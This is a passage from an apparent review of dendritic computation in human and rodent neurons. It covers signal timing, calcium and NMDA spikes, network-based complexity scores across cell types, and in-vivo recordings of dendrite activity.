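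This extra speed mostly compensates for distance. Shapira and colleagues report that the path from one soma to the next, along the axon and dendrite, is 385 µm in humans and 262 µm in rats. But in connected pairs of cells, the delay between a spike and the start of the response was about 1.1 milliseconds in both species. Signals from the farthest dendrites still took up to 25 milliseconds to reach the soma in simulated human cells, compared with 13 in rats.

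The voltage at the soma peaks sooner in human neurons than in rat neurons. This seems to be mainly because the dense dendrites around the human soma draw current away from it. Giving simulated human cells the basal dendrites of a rat largely removed the difference.

Low membrane capacitance might also speed up signals, because the membrane needs less charge to change its voltage by a given amount. In 2016, Guy Eyal, Idan Segev and colleagues fitted models to six human layer 2/3 cells and estimated a capacitance of 0.5 µF/cm², half the usual value. If they are right, a brief input of fixed charge would at first change the local voltage twice as much.

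Later measurements make it doubtful that human membranes have an unusually low capacitance. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues pulled small balls of membrane from the somas of layer 5 cells and found about 0.9 µF/cm² in both species. Layer 2/3 could still have been different, but the researchers who measured signal speed used the same technique there and found 0.99 µF/cm² in 19 human cells and 1.09 in 20 rat cells, a difference that could be due to chance. When they fitted models to whole cells, however, the human capacitance again came out lower. The fits also gave human membranes a higher resistance, so the time constant was about 11 milliseconds in both species. Even if the capacitance is lower, human membranes may therefore not respond any faster overall.

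### Calcium spikes that shrink with stronger input

In 2020, Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported a new kind of dendritic spike in human layer 2/3 cells. They injected current into the apical dendrites of cells in slices and recorded from both the dendrite and the soma. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) reports that the current produced trains of fast calcium spikes, sometimes without any spike at the soma. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the dendrites kept spiking when the researchers blocked sodium but stopped when they blocked calcium. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* notes that the spikes also appeared in tissue from tumour patients, so epilepsy alone probably does not explain them.

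The calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and became smaller as the current increased. This lets a single dendrite compute XOR, which no single weighted sum and threshold can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a dendrite receives a total input $u$ and produces a spike of size

$$a(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u < 1 \\[2pt] e^{-(u-1)/0.3} & u \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

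Two groups of synapses, X and Y, each contribute an input of 1.1 when active, and the soma fires if the dendritic spike has a size of at least 0.5.

| Active inputs | Total input $u$ | Size of dendritic spike | Soma fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| X | 1.1 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Y | 1.1 | 0.72 | Yes |
| X and Y | 2.2 | 0.02 | No |

Either input alone brings the dendrite just above the threshold and triggers a large spike. Both together push it so far past the threshold that the spike almost vanishes. An ordinary dendritic spike could not produce this pattern, because it would be at least as large with both inputs as with one.

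The result depends on the strength of the inputs, which in this example must each be between 1 and about 1.2. At 1.3, the soma does not fire whether one input is active or both are. At 0.55, only the two inputs together reach the dendritic threshold, so the same dendrite computes AND. The soma must also be far enough away that the remaining current from both inputs does not make it fire directly.

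Gidon and colleagues recorded the calcium spikes and how they shrank as the injected current increased, but the XOR operation came from a simulation. In their compartmental model of a human layer 2/3 cell, two input pathways reached the apical dendrite, which produced a calcium spike when either pathway was active alone but not when both were. Shapira and colleagues describe the rest of the model as logic gates too. NMDA spikes made the basal and tuft dendrites act as AND gates, and the soma acted as an OR gate, firing if any of its dendritic inputs was strong enough.

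Synapses deliver current less neatly than an electrode, and the evidence that they can produce the same effect is mixed. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* describes a simulated dendrite whose synapses received random spikes at 20 per second. As more synapses became active, the response rose and then fell when the model included Gidon and colleagues' calcium channels, but rose and levelled off without them. Yoon, however, saw no XOR-like response when activating up to 35 real synapses on a branch of the apical tuft. This does not refute the original finding, because Yoon recorded only at the soma and the synapses may have delivered too little current to where calcium spikes arise.

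It is also unclear whether these spikes are unique to humans. Larkum, quoted in an article that ECN Berlin republished, says almost nothing is known about such dendrites in other species. Fişek and Häusser compare the spikes to the calcium spikes of rodent Purkinje cells and to dendritic spikes in rodent layer 2/3 cells, though with some key differences. They also point out that Gidon and colleagues found human layer 2/3 dendrites more excitable than rodent ones, whereas Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found the opposite in layer 5. A finding in one layer may therefore not apply to human pyramidal cells in general.

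### The dispute over NMDA spikes

In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), Eyal, Segev and colleagues added synapses and spikes to their six models. They inferred that the conductance of human NMDA receptors rises unusually steeply with voltage. In their models, a human cell could produce about 25 NMDA spikes at once on separate branches, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Shapira and colleagues report that, by Poirazi and Mel's formula, a human cell has ten times the memory capacity of a rodent cell because it has more of these subunits and more synapses (about 30,000).

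These numbers depend on several assumptions. Eyal and colleagues used drugs to isolate the NMDA response in several cells, but fitted its voltage dependence using the one cell they had already modeled. The six models also use the disputed capacitance of 0.5 µF/cm².

A steeper conductance-voltage curve makes NMDA spikes more abrupt, but not necessarily easier to trigger. In Jahr and Stevens's formula, raising the steepness $\gamma$ from 0.062 to 0.08 per millivolt, with the other constants unchanged, makes the conductance rise 22-fold between −65 and −20 mV instead of about 8-fold. But it also lowers the conductance at both voltages, so the synapses supply less current to start a spike.

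In 2022, Testa-Silva and colleagues tested real human cells by stimulating them electrically or with glutamate from a fine pipette. According to Yoon's summary, fewer than 30 per cent of human layer 2/3 cells showed NMDA-dependent amplification, compared with more than 70 per cent of mouse cells. The balance between AMPA and NMDA receptors was similar in the two species. The team's simulations suggested that amplification differed mainly because human dendrites are thicker. In cable theory, the input resistance of a long cylinder is inversely proportional to its diameter raised to the power 3/2, so a branch that is 25 per cent thicker needs about 40 per cent more current to reach the same voltage.

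However, average thickness may be misleading. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports many narrow points along human dendrites and proposes that they create small compartments where voltage rises easily. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* also cites experiments by Gooch and colleagues, who concluded that dendrites in the two species combine strong inputs in much the same way.

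Yoon activated synapses more precisely, using a laser to release glutamate almost simultaneously at 20 to 35 of them along 30 to 50 µm of a branch. Calcium imaging showed when the branch began to amplify its inputs. In human layer 2/3 cells, all three kinds of thin dendrite could amplify their inputs, at 24 sites in the tuft, 16 on oblique dendrites and 20 on basal ones.

Yoon then measured how large the summed input had to be at the soma before amplification began. This threshold fell linearly with the synapses' distance from the apical trunk, with the same slope for all three kinds of dendrite. Distance to the soma predicted the threshold poorly. Rat cells from layers 2/3 and 5 showed a similar relationship. This may be because signals lose much of their voltage in thin branches but little along the trunk. Inputs far out on a thin branch would then start an NMDA response when the soma's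 voltage had barely changed.

When the active synapses are close to the trunk, the cell may fire before the branch starts to amplify, which would hide the amplification from an electrode at the soma. Experiments that activate too few synapses, or synapses too close to the trunk, can therefore make a nonlinear dendrite seem linear. This may account for some of Testa-Silva and colleagues' negative results, although the problem would have to affect human cells more often than mouse cells. Disease could also contribute, since Yoon found higher thresholds in tissue from epilepsy patients than from tumour patients.

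Yoon's results make it unlikely that most human layer 2/3 cells lack NMDA-dependent amplification, but human branches may still need more input than mouse branches to reach it. Eyal and colleagues' 25 spikes are therefore best read as the most a human cell could produce if enough synapses were active on every branch, not the number it usually produces. This maximum is only 1.8 times the rat figure, in a tree about twice as long, so human dendrites seem to have more subunits mainly because their total length is greater.

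## Complexity compared across cell types, layers and species

Counting NMDA spikes compares only one property of human and rat neurons. To compare whole input-output functions, Aizenbud and colleagues trained the same kind of artificial network to copy 24 simulated cells, and treated a cell as more complex if the network copied it less accurately. They released the work as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *PNAS* in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

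### One score for 24 cells

The network is a TCN with three layers of 128 units. For each cell, it learned from 10,000 simulations of ten seconds each and then predicted the spikes in new simulations, millisecond by millisecond. The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) converts the accuracy of those predictions, measured as an AUC, into a score that rises with the network's errors:

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}(100)}$$

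An AUC of 0.999 gives an FCI of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an FCI of 1. For one rat cell from layer 2/3, the network reached an AUC of 0.9976. For a human cell from the same layer, it reached 0.9928. Their scores are

$$\text{FCI}_{\text{rat}} = \frac{\log_{10}(2.4)}{2} = 0.19, \qquad \text{FCI}_{\text{human}} = \frac{\log_{10}(7.2)}{2} = 0.43$$

The network's AUC falls short of 1 by three times as much for the human cell as for the rat cell. Both cells fire once per second, so in each second the network ranks about seven silent milliseconds above the one with the spike for the human cell, and two or three for the rat cell.

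Aizenbud and colleagues used 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells, three from each of four cortical layers. All the models had the same passive membrane properties, with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. The researchers adjusted the input rates until each cell fired once per second on average, so that differences in firing rate would not affect the scores. The average scores were:

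| Layer | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| All cells | 0.22 | 0.38 |

These averages come from the 24 scores the researchers released on Hugging Face. The overall means match those in the preprint. The highest rat score (0.25) is below the lowest human score (0.31). On the AUC scale, the difference between the means corresponds to about twice the shortfall.

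The differences between layers are less certain. In rats, layer 5 cells scored significantly higher than layer 2/3 cells (p = 0.048). In humans, layer 2/3 cells scored higher than those in layer 4 (p = 0.013) and layer 5 (p = 0.010). But the sample has only three cells per layer, and comparing every pair of the four layers takes six tests per species. None of these results would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

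Training also adds noise to the scores. For one rat layer 5 cell, three training runs from different random starting points gave scores of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, a wider spread than the gap between any two rat layers. The published score is the lowest of the three runs. If the runs are averaged, the same layer still scores highest in each species, so the pattern may be real, but testing it requires more cells. Aizenbud and colleagues note that layer 2/3 is also unusually large in the human cortex. If the pattern holds, humans would have both more layer 2/3 cells and more complex ones.

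### Tree size and synapse settings

Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features of dendritic trees to find out which ones correlate with a high FCI. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor, explaining 74 per cent of the variance in FCI. The number of branches that start and end at a fork explained only 29 per cent.

Combining dendritic area with three other features raised the figure to 88 per cent, but with 58 features to choose from and only 24 cells, some combinations will fit well by chance. The preprint also reports that 23 features explain the scores completely. Almost any 23 features would do so, because a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit 24 numbers exactly.

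The cells also differed in their synapses. Rat cells had synaptic settings based on rat data, while human cells had the stronger and more steeply voltage-dependent NMDA conductances from Eyal and colleagues' *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human average fell from 0.38 to about 0.26, while the rat average stayed at 0.22. Human cells still scored significantly higher (p = 0.022), but the gap shrank by about three quarters. With rat synapses, the average human cell scored only slightly higher than a rat layer 5 cell.

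Two hybrid synapses raised the scores only slightly above those for rat synapses. One combined rat conductances with the steeper human voltage dependence, and the other combined human conductances with the rat voltage dependence. The full human settings raised the scores significantly in both rat and human dendritic trees, so the large effect requires both changes. On one simulated branch, human synapses began to produce a steep, NMDA-driven response when about 35 were active at once, while rat synapses showed no such jump with up to 50.

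The result therefore depends heavily on disputed measurements. Experiments on human tissue have given conflicting results about how readily thin branches amplify their inputs, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* calls for more research on the active properties of human dendrites. If human synapses turned out to behave like the rat synapses in these models, the average human shortfall from a perfect AUC would be about 20 per cent larger than the rat shortfall, instead of twice as large.

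The synapses could also have inflated the correlation with dendritic area. If that analysis used each species' own synapses, most of the cells with the largest trees would have had human synapses, so the correlation would partly reflect the synapses' effect.

### What the scores leave out

Aizenbud and colleagues modeled all the dendrites as passive, apart from the NMDA receptors at their synapses. The rat layer 5 models therefore could not produce the calcium spikes that underlie BAC firing, and the human layer 2/3 models lacked the calcium spikes that shrink with stronger input. The researchers explain that accurate, experimentally tested models of active dendrites are still rare.

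The three-layer network copied a passive-dendrite version of Hay and colleagues' rat layer 5 cell model with an AUC of 0.997. Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers to reach 0.991 for the model with active dendrites. The two studies also used different synapses and inputs, so dendritic channels may not explain the whole difference. Still, restoring the channels could change how the cells rank, especially if they add more complexity to some cell types than to others.

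Larger dendritic trees also received more synapses, because the models had a fixed number per micrometre. A network of the same depth and width had to learn the effects of more inputs from the same number of simulations. A large cell might therefore score higher even if it only added its inputs. Fitting the network to point neurons with the same numbers of inputs would show how much of the score comes from input count alone.

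The choice of input could matter too. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* proposes that the best dendritic nonlinearity for a cell depends on the firing patterns of the neurons that contact it. The theory accurately predicted how two types of pyramidal cell responded to patterned glutamate uncaging. If dendrites are tuned this way, random input could miss the responses that matter most for a particular type of cell.

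The study also can't show whether humans are exceptional among mammals, because the only other species it included was the rat. A press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, nevertheless claims that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals". Shapira and colleagues note that other mammals also have cortical neurons with large dendritic trees. Since tree size predicts the score, some of those neurons might score as high as human ones.

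### Why the score does not count operations

Every AUC behind the published scores is above 0.991, the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues used for a good enough fit. By that standard, three layers are enough for all 24 human and rat cells. The FCI compares the small errors that remain in these fairly accurate copies.

The ranking of cells by complexity seems reasonably stable. Two-layer and seven-layer networks ranked a subset of the cells in almost the same order. But the scores depend on the network. Dolan (2026) explains in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that a network that is too shallow or too deep can compress the differences between cells.

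A score of 0.43 doesn't mean that a cell is 2.3 times as complex as one with a score of 0.19, because the zero point is a convention. An AUC of 0.9995, for example, would give a negative score. The score also doesn't measure how many operations a cell needs, because every cell was paired with a network of the same depth and width.

Converting the score into operations would require knowing how quickly the error falls as the network grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortfall follows a power law in the number of operations $N$:

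$$1-\text{AUC} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The human layer 2/3 cell has three times the rat cell's shortfall, so the network would have to grow by a factor of $3^{1/\alpha}$ to copy it as accurately as it copies the rat cell. That factor is 3 if $\alpha$ is 1, 9 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 81 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. The two FCI scores are compatible with all three factors.

The released data include results for networks with one, two, three and seven layers, which could help estimate such a curve for each cell. But the curve would apply only to TCNs, and another architecture, the Branch-ELM, matched a TCN's accuracy on a layer 5 cell while using nearly 1,900 times fewer parameters.

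A high score also doesn't guarantee useful computing power, although AlphaGalileo equates the two. A cell that scrambled its inputs in an arbitrary but consistent way would be very hard to copy, but its output might be of no use to other neurons.

### Pyramidal cells of the hippocampus

Aizenbud and colleagues suggest extending the FCI to CA1 and CA3 pyramidal cells and to Purkinje cells. So far, comparisons of these cells between humans and rodents have relied on other measures.

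*Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports an average total dendritic length of 18.6 mm for human CA1 cells and 11.6 mm for human layer 2/3 cells. Rodent CA1 cells are also large, at 12.9 mm, so the difference between species is smaller than in layer 2/3. Shapira and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Mertens and colleagues nevertheless found that memory capacity increases from rat to human CA1 cells by a similar factor to the tenfold increase in layer 2/3. These estimates do not measure how hard a cell's spikes are to predict.

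The FCI would have to be computed from models with active dendrites to be informative about CA1, because the dendritic sodium channels were the hardest part of Kim and colleagues' simulated CA1 cell to model.

### Purkinje cells

Purkinje cells have some of the largest dendritic trees in the brain, and these trees are far larger in humans than in mice. Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, reconstructed six human cells from two autopsies and 19 mouse cells. Total dendritic length averaged 20.2 mm in the human cells and 2.8 mm in the mouse cells. The estimated number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, was about 38,000 per human cell and 5,000 per mouse cell. The human cells varied widely, and the largest had nearly 98,000 spines.

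Masoli and colleagues then built compartmental models to estimate how many parts of each dendritic tree could work independently. They injected an oscillating current into one branch at a time and counted how many branches responded together. On average, about 31 of 250 spiny branches did so in the mouse models and 15 of 750 in the human ones. Dividing the total number of branches by the average group size gives 8 independent compartments for a mouse cell and 51 for a human cell.

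The method is probably biased towards finding more independent branches in large cells. It counted two branches as independent if the voltage change in one, divided by the current applied to the other, was below a fixed threshold of 10 megohms. The input resistance at the soma was 31 megohms in the mouse models but only 13 in the human ones, so the same current changes the voltage less in a human cell. More pairs of branches therefore fall below the threshold in human cells, even if the voltage fades by the same proportion between them.

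Each input also had less influence in the human models, which needed 200 active synapses to match the burst frequency that 50 produced in the mouse models. Because the models assumed that both species have the same types of ion channel, the difference in compartments comes mainly from the shape of the dendritic trees. The result was checked against recordings from only three human cells.

Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, also found that all their human Purkinje cells had several main branches, whereas only some mouse cells do. Mouse cells with several main branches can receive more than one climbing fibre (a powerful excitatory input from the brainstem), which allows different parts of the dendritic tree to signal independently.

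More compartments do not necessarily make a neuron's output harder to predict. Masoli and colleagues cite earlier work that describes rodent Purkinje cells as perceptrons that encode their inputs linearly. If that is right, a single weighted sum could predict much of a Purkinje cell's firing despite its enormous dendritic tree. *Purkinje cell models* (Fernández Santoro, Karim and colleagues, 2024) reviews compartmental models that reproduce the cell's firing patterns. Fitting networks of increasing size to one of these models would directly test whether a weighted sum is enough.

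### Fast-spiking interneurons

Fast-spiking basket cells are inhibitory neurons that contact many other cells near their somas, where inhibition can most directly prevent a spike. Researchers have usually treated basket cells as point neurons. In *Challenging the point neuron dogma* (2019), Alexandra Tzilivaki, George Kastellakis and Panayiota Poirazi tested this assumption with compartmental models of five cells from the rat hippocampus and three from the mouse prefrontal cortex.

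Every model cell had two types of dendrite. Branches with a large volume produced sodium spikes and amplified their inputs. In smaller branches, the same input caused a larger and faster voltage change, which opened potassium channels that brought the voltage back down before a spike could start. These branches summed their inputs sublinearly. When the researchers gave all the branches the dimensions of one type, all the branches behaved like that type.

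The researchers then tried to predict each cell's firing rate from the number of active synapses on each branch. They compared a single weighted sum with a two-layer network that used one nonlinear function for the large branches and another for the small ones. Averaged over the eight cells, the models explained these shares of the variance:

| Active synapses | Single weighted sum | Two-layer network |
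|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 84% |
| 40 | 57% | 86% |
| 60 | 50% | 80% |

The number of active synapses was fixed within each row, so only their locations could affect the firing rate, which makes the test hard for a single sum. The single sum did much better when the number also varied, as it had for Poirazi, Brannon and Mel's pyramidal cell.

The models suggest that basket cells are more than point neurons, but they don't show that basket cells are as complex as pyramidal cells. The fits predicted average firing rates, not individual spikes, so the percentages cannot be compared with the FCI. Basket cells have few NMDA receptors, according to *Spatial integration of dendrites in fast-spiking basket cells*. A shallow network might therefore be enough to reproduce their behavior, as it was for Beniaguev and colleagues' layer 5 cell without its NMDA current. However, basket cells' sodium spikes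 and potassium channels could make them harder to reproduce than that comparison implies. Ghafourpour and colleagues' networks for human inhibitory neurons cannot settle this, because those networks took no synaptic input.

### Granule cells

Granule cells in the cerebellum make up roughly 80 per cent of the human brain's neurons, so most neurons are neither pyramidal cells nor Purkinje cells. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and nearly all of these are granule cells, which provide most of the Purkinje cells' excitatory input. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent, and not all of those are pyramidal cells.

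A granule cell has about four short dendrites, each of which typically receives one excitatory input. If each input is either active or silent, there are only 16 possible patterns of excitation at any moment, so a 16-entry table could list the cell's response to each. Inhibition and the timing of inputs also affect the response, but predicting it is still far simpler than predicting the output of a cell with 10,000 synapses.

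The dendrites are also too short to be electrically isolated. With the membrane values from Aizenbud and colleagues' models, a dendrite one micrometre thick has a length constant of 0.58 mm. A dendrite 20 micrometres long would span less than 4 per cent of that distance, so its voltage would stay close to the soma's. Modellers can therefore reasonably use a single voltage for the whole cell, as *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling* does.

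A granule cell might compute some functions that are not linearly separable, because saturating synapses can make this possible even in a cell whose voltage is the same throughout. But it has little room for separate dendritic subunits, so a multiplier measured on cortical pyramidal cells would greatly overstate its complexity. The effect of this error on a whole-brain total would depend on granule cells' share of the computation, since each has far fewer synapses than a pyramidal cell.

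## Dendritic activity in living animals

The scores that rank cell types come from simulated neurons with random input, and those simulations are based mostly on recordings from brain slices. In *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception*, Manita, Miyakawa and colleagues (2017) still considered the role of dendritic spikes in normal brain function unknown, perhaps because so few experiments had used living animals. Many more experiments in living animals since then leave little doubt that dendrites are active in a working brain, but their results conflict on whether individual branches act independently.

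### Three ways to record from dendrites

A patch electrode is a fine glass pipette that seals onto the membrane and measures its voltage directly, with submillisecond precision. It gives the clearest record of a dendritic spike, but usually from one place per cell, so it can't show whether other branches spiked. It also works best on thick dendrites. *Dendritic excitation–inhibition balance shapes cerebellar output during motor behaviour* reports dendritic recordings from 19 Purkinje cells in 17 moving mice. Those dendrites were 3 to 8 micrometres thick, whereas many branches of cortical cells are about 1 micrometre thick.

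Calcium imaging can record activity in many branches at once. The cell produces a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and a microscope records the glow. But the signal is slow and misses many electrical events. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, calibrated two common indicators in slices of mouse visual cortex. Neither reliably detected single spikes, and spikes triggered at the soma produced a clear signal in the outer dendrite only at rates above 50 per second. Calcium imaging may therefore miss small depolarisations, inhibition and brief sodium spikes.

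Voltage imaging uses a membrane protein whose brightness follows the voltage. Keijser and Sadeh (2026), in *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*, explain that this is hard because the signal is small and brief. A spike changes the protein's brightness by about 10 per cent for about a millisecond, while a calcium event changes the brightness of a calcium indicator by about 100 per cent for 100 milliseconds. Detecting spikes therefore takes strong light, which bleaches the protein and typically limits a recording to several minutes.

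### Blocking dendritic spikes

In 2013, Spencer Smith, Ikuko Smith, Tiago Branco and Michael Häusser placed patch electrodes on the dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised and awake mice. Many of these cells respond best to edges or stripes of a particular orientation. Goetz, Groen and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo*, describe how the dendrites spiked at high frequency when the mouse saw the cell's preferred orientation, but not when it saw others. Smith and colleagues then suppressed the dendritic spikes, either by making the cell's voltage more negative or by filling the cell with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors from inside. Both treatments made the voltage at the soma less selective for orientation.

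Maria Lavzin, Jackie Schiller and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2012. They recorded from cells in layer 4 of the whisker cortex, which respond best when a whisker bends in a particular direction. According to *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, these cells' dendrites combined inputs from the thalamus and the cortex supralinearly in anaesthetised mice. Blocking NMDA receptors in the recorded cell weakened its preference for one direction.

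Both experiments changed one cell and left the surrounding circuit alone, so the lost selectivity must have come from the recorded cell. The results also suggest that NMDA current did more than scale all responses equally, whereas in Ujfalussy and colleagues' simulations equal scaling was most of its effect. If the preferred stimulus produced 10 mV and another produced 5 mV, halving both would keep the ratio at two to one. For the ratio to fall, the preferred response must lose a larger fraction of its size. But the treatments reached the whole cell, so the experiments can't show whether each branch amplifies its own inputs or the dendritic tree amplifies its total input once.

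Dendrites also seem to matter for learning. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that activating layer 1 inhibitory cells that act on tuft dendrites made animals worse at relearning after the rules changed, but did not affect behaviour they had already learned. Here too the inhibition would have affected whole tufts, and probably those of many cells at once.

### Dendritic spike rates in moving rats

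In 2017, Jason Moore, Mayank Mehta and colleagues reported unexpectedly high dendritic activity in the parietal cortex of freely moving rats. They implanted tetrodes, which are bundles of four fine wires. In some cases, glial cells seem to have sealed a wire tip against a dendrite, which let the researchers record its voltage for days. These dendrites spiked about five times as often as somas while the rats slept, and up to ten times as often while they explored.

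If those ratios hold within a single cell, most dendritic spikes must be local. Each somatic spike can send at most one spike back into a dendrite, so backpropagation could explain no more than 20 per cent of dendritic spikes at a ratio of five, and 10 per cent at a ratio of ten.

It is still disputed whether the ratios hold within a single cell. Moore and colleagues identified the dendrites from the shape of the signal, without seeing them, and called them "putative". The somatic rates came from other neurons, so a dendrite that belonged to an unusually active cell would seem to produce many spikes of its own. The wire and the tissue's reaction to it might also have made the dendrite more excitable. Recording from a dendrite and its own soma together would settle the question.

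### Dendrites and somas active together

In 2019, two groups used calcium imaging to make such paired recordings from layer 5 cells in the visual cortex of awake mice that were free to run on a treadmill. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread and highly correlated somato-dendritic activity in cortical layer 5 neurons*, imaged the soma and a point on the apical trunk about 360 micrometres away. They detected dendritic activity in 156 of 157 pairs with an active soma. Weighted by size, about 97 per cent of the activity occurred in the soma and trunk together.

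This weighting favours large events, so small local ones would hardly affect it. When Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues counted every rise in calcium equally, 84 per cent of the rises in a typical dendrite had a matching rise at the soma, and 73 per cent of those at the soma had a matching rise in the dendrite.

Francioni and colleagues followed the signals into the tuft in 70 branches of 14 cells. Activity in branches of the same cell had an average correlation of 0.92, and fewer than 3 per cent of events appeared in one branch but not another. Most of these were probably shared events that were too faint to detect in one branch, because lowering the detection threshold in that branch by 30 per cent reduced the share of such events from 3.8 to 0.8 per cent. About 40 per cent of somatic events faded before they reached the outer tuft, but only 1.4 per cent of tuft events occurred without a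 somatic one. In both studies, neither visual stimulation nor running changed the coupling.

The 1.4 per cent figure seems incompatible with Moore and colleagues' result, which would mean that at least 80 per cent of dendritic spikes are local. But calcium imaging may miss the brief spikes that the tetrodes recorded, and one calcium event can represent a whole burst of spikes.

Dendrites may do more than follow the soma, even though the activity of the two is highly correlated. In slices, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that the trunk lit up only when it produced a dendritic spike, so they interpret the correlation as evidence that dendritic spikes are a routine part of the cell's activity. A dendritic spike can cause a burst at the soma or result from one, and calcium imaging is too slow to show which came first.

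Shared activity can also hide separate computations. The model neuron that fires for a colour with a shape depends on its two dendrites processing their inputs separately. If its output spikes travelled back and raised calcium in both dendrites, the two branches would look perfectly correlated. There is some evidence of this masking in layer 5 cells of the motor cortex. Hill, Varga and colleagues (2013) found small, local calcium signals in these cells below the firing threshold, but uniform signals across branches when the cell fired. Francioni and colleagues also warn that global events may mask local ones. They analysed their signals at about five frames per second, far too slowly to separate a local spike from a global one 20 milliseconds later.

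### Compartments in the motor cortex

Otor, Achvat and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic compartmental computations in tuft dendrites of layer 5 neurons*, found more independent dendritic activity when they mapped the tufts of layer 5 cells in the motor cortex during motor tasks. In cells whose apical trunk forked early, different parts of the tuft represented different combinations of movement variables, both within and between its two halves, whereas in cells whose trunk forked late, the whole tuft was active together. Otor and colleagues attribute the difference to the dendrites' shape and how they recruit NMDA spikes.

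Brain movement and light from neighbouring cells can create false local signals in calcium imaging, but these artefacts should have affected both groups of cells. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that some tufts divide into compartments. It also shows why a correlation measured in one set of cells may not apply to another. Most of the cells that Francioni and colleagues studied appeared to belong to the same broad class, which sends axons out of the cortex, so cell class alone probably doesn't explain the different results. Their mice were only watching patterns, whereas a motor task may activate the tuft differently.

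A tuft can carry different information from the soma even if it never acts alone. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged layer 5 cells in the frontal cortex of mice that licked left or right on cue. Activity in both tufts and somas rose after the cue. Activity linked to the tongue touching its target doubled from baseline in somas but did not change significantly in tufts. When the researchers moved the targets, some tuft dendrites responded strongly after a mouse missed and then corrected its lick.

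Scheib and colleagues imaged tufts and somas on alternate days, so they could not compare a tuft with its own soma at the same moment. If the tuft was active during only some somatic events, as it was in the visual cortex, tuft and somatic activity could differ in this way even if the tuft was never active independently of the soma.

### What voltage imaging adds

Voltage imaging can show the order of events that calcium imaging blurs. Researchers used a small prism implanted in the brain to image CA1 cells, from basal to apical dendrites, in mice navigating a virtual environment. Although the dendrites have many branches, two or three electrical compartments accounted for most of the voltage changes. Fast dendritic spikes almost always began as spikes travelling back from the soma. Some of these then triggered a slow plateau in the apical dendrites, which drove a burst at the soma. The dendrites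 therefore changed the cell's output by responding as a large unit to the cell's own firing, much as in BAC firing.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in CA2, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, where backpropagating spikes dominated the calcium signals in the dendrites. Single spikes mainly affected the soma and nearby dendrites, while bursts spread farther and sometimes entered some branches but not others.

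Recordings from CA3 give more support to independence. Losonczy, Noguchi, Terada and colleagues imaged voltage in three dimensions along the dendrites and somas of CA3 cells while mice looked for water in virtual environments. Their data release, *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026), states their conclusion in its title. The Transmitter's *dendrites compute independently of cell body* reports that in new environments, dendritic events came before changes at the soma, which would be hard to explain if the dendrites only reflected activity at the soma. This order fits the idea that local events help a cell learn a new place, but it does not show how the branches' signals combine to produce a spike.

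Dendrites look less independent in calcium recordings from the same type of cell. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, found that dendrites were generally active in step with the soma during virtual navigation, though less so farther from the soma. They also identified fast dendritic events that weakened greatly on the way to the soma, and slow events that involved the whole cell. Both studies could be right if calcium imaging mainly detects the large shared events.

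In layer 2/3 of the cortex, the answer seems to depend on the size of the input. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, used light to excite chosen parts of a cell while imaging its soma and dendrites. They found that much of the tree shared the same voltage, with few signs of separate compartments. Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026), in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, looked at much smaller events. They imaged voltage in dendritic spines while recording from the soma with a patch electrode, mostly in anaesthetised mice:

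| Event | Spine | Nearby dendrite | Soma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, with the soma at rest | 23 mV | 15 mV | 0.6 mV |
| Isolated input triggered by light | 11 mV | 7 mV | 0.3 mV |
| Many inputs triggered by an electrode | 5 mV | not reported for all spines | 13 mV |

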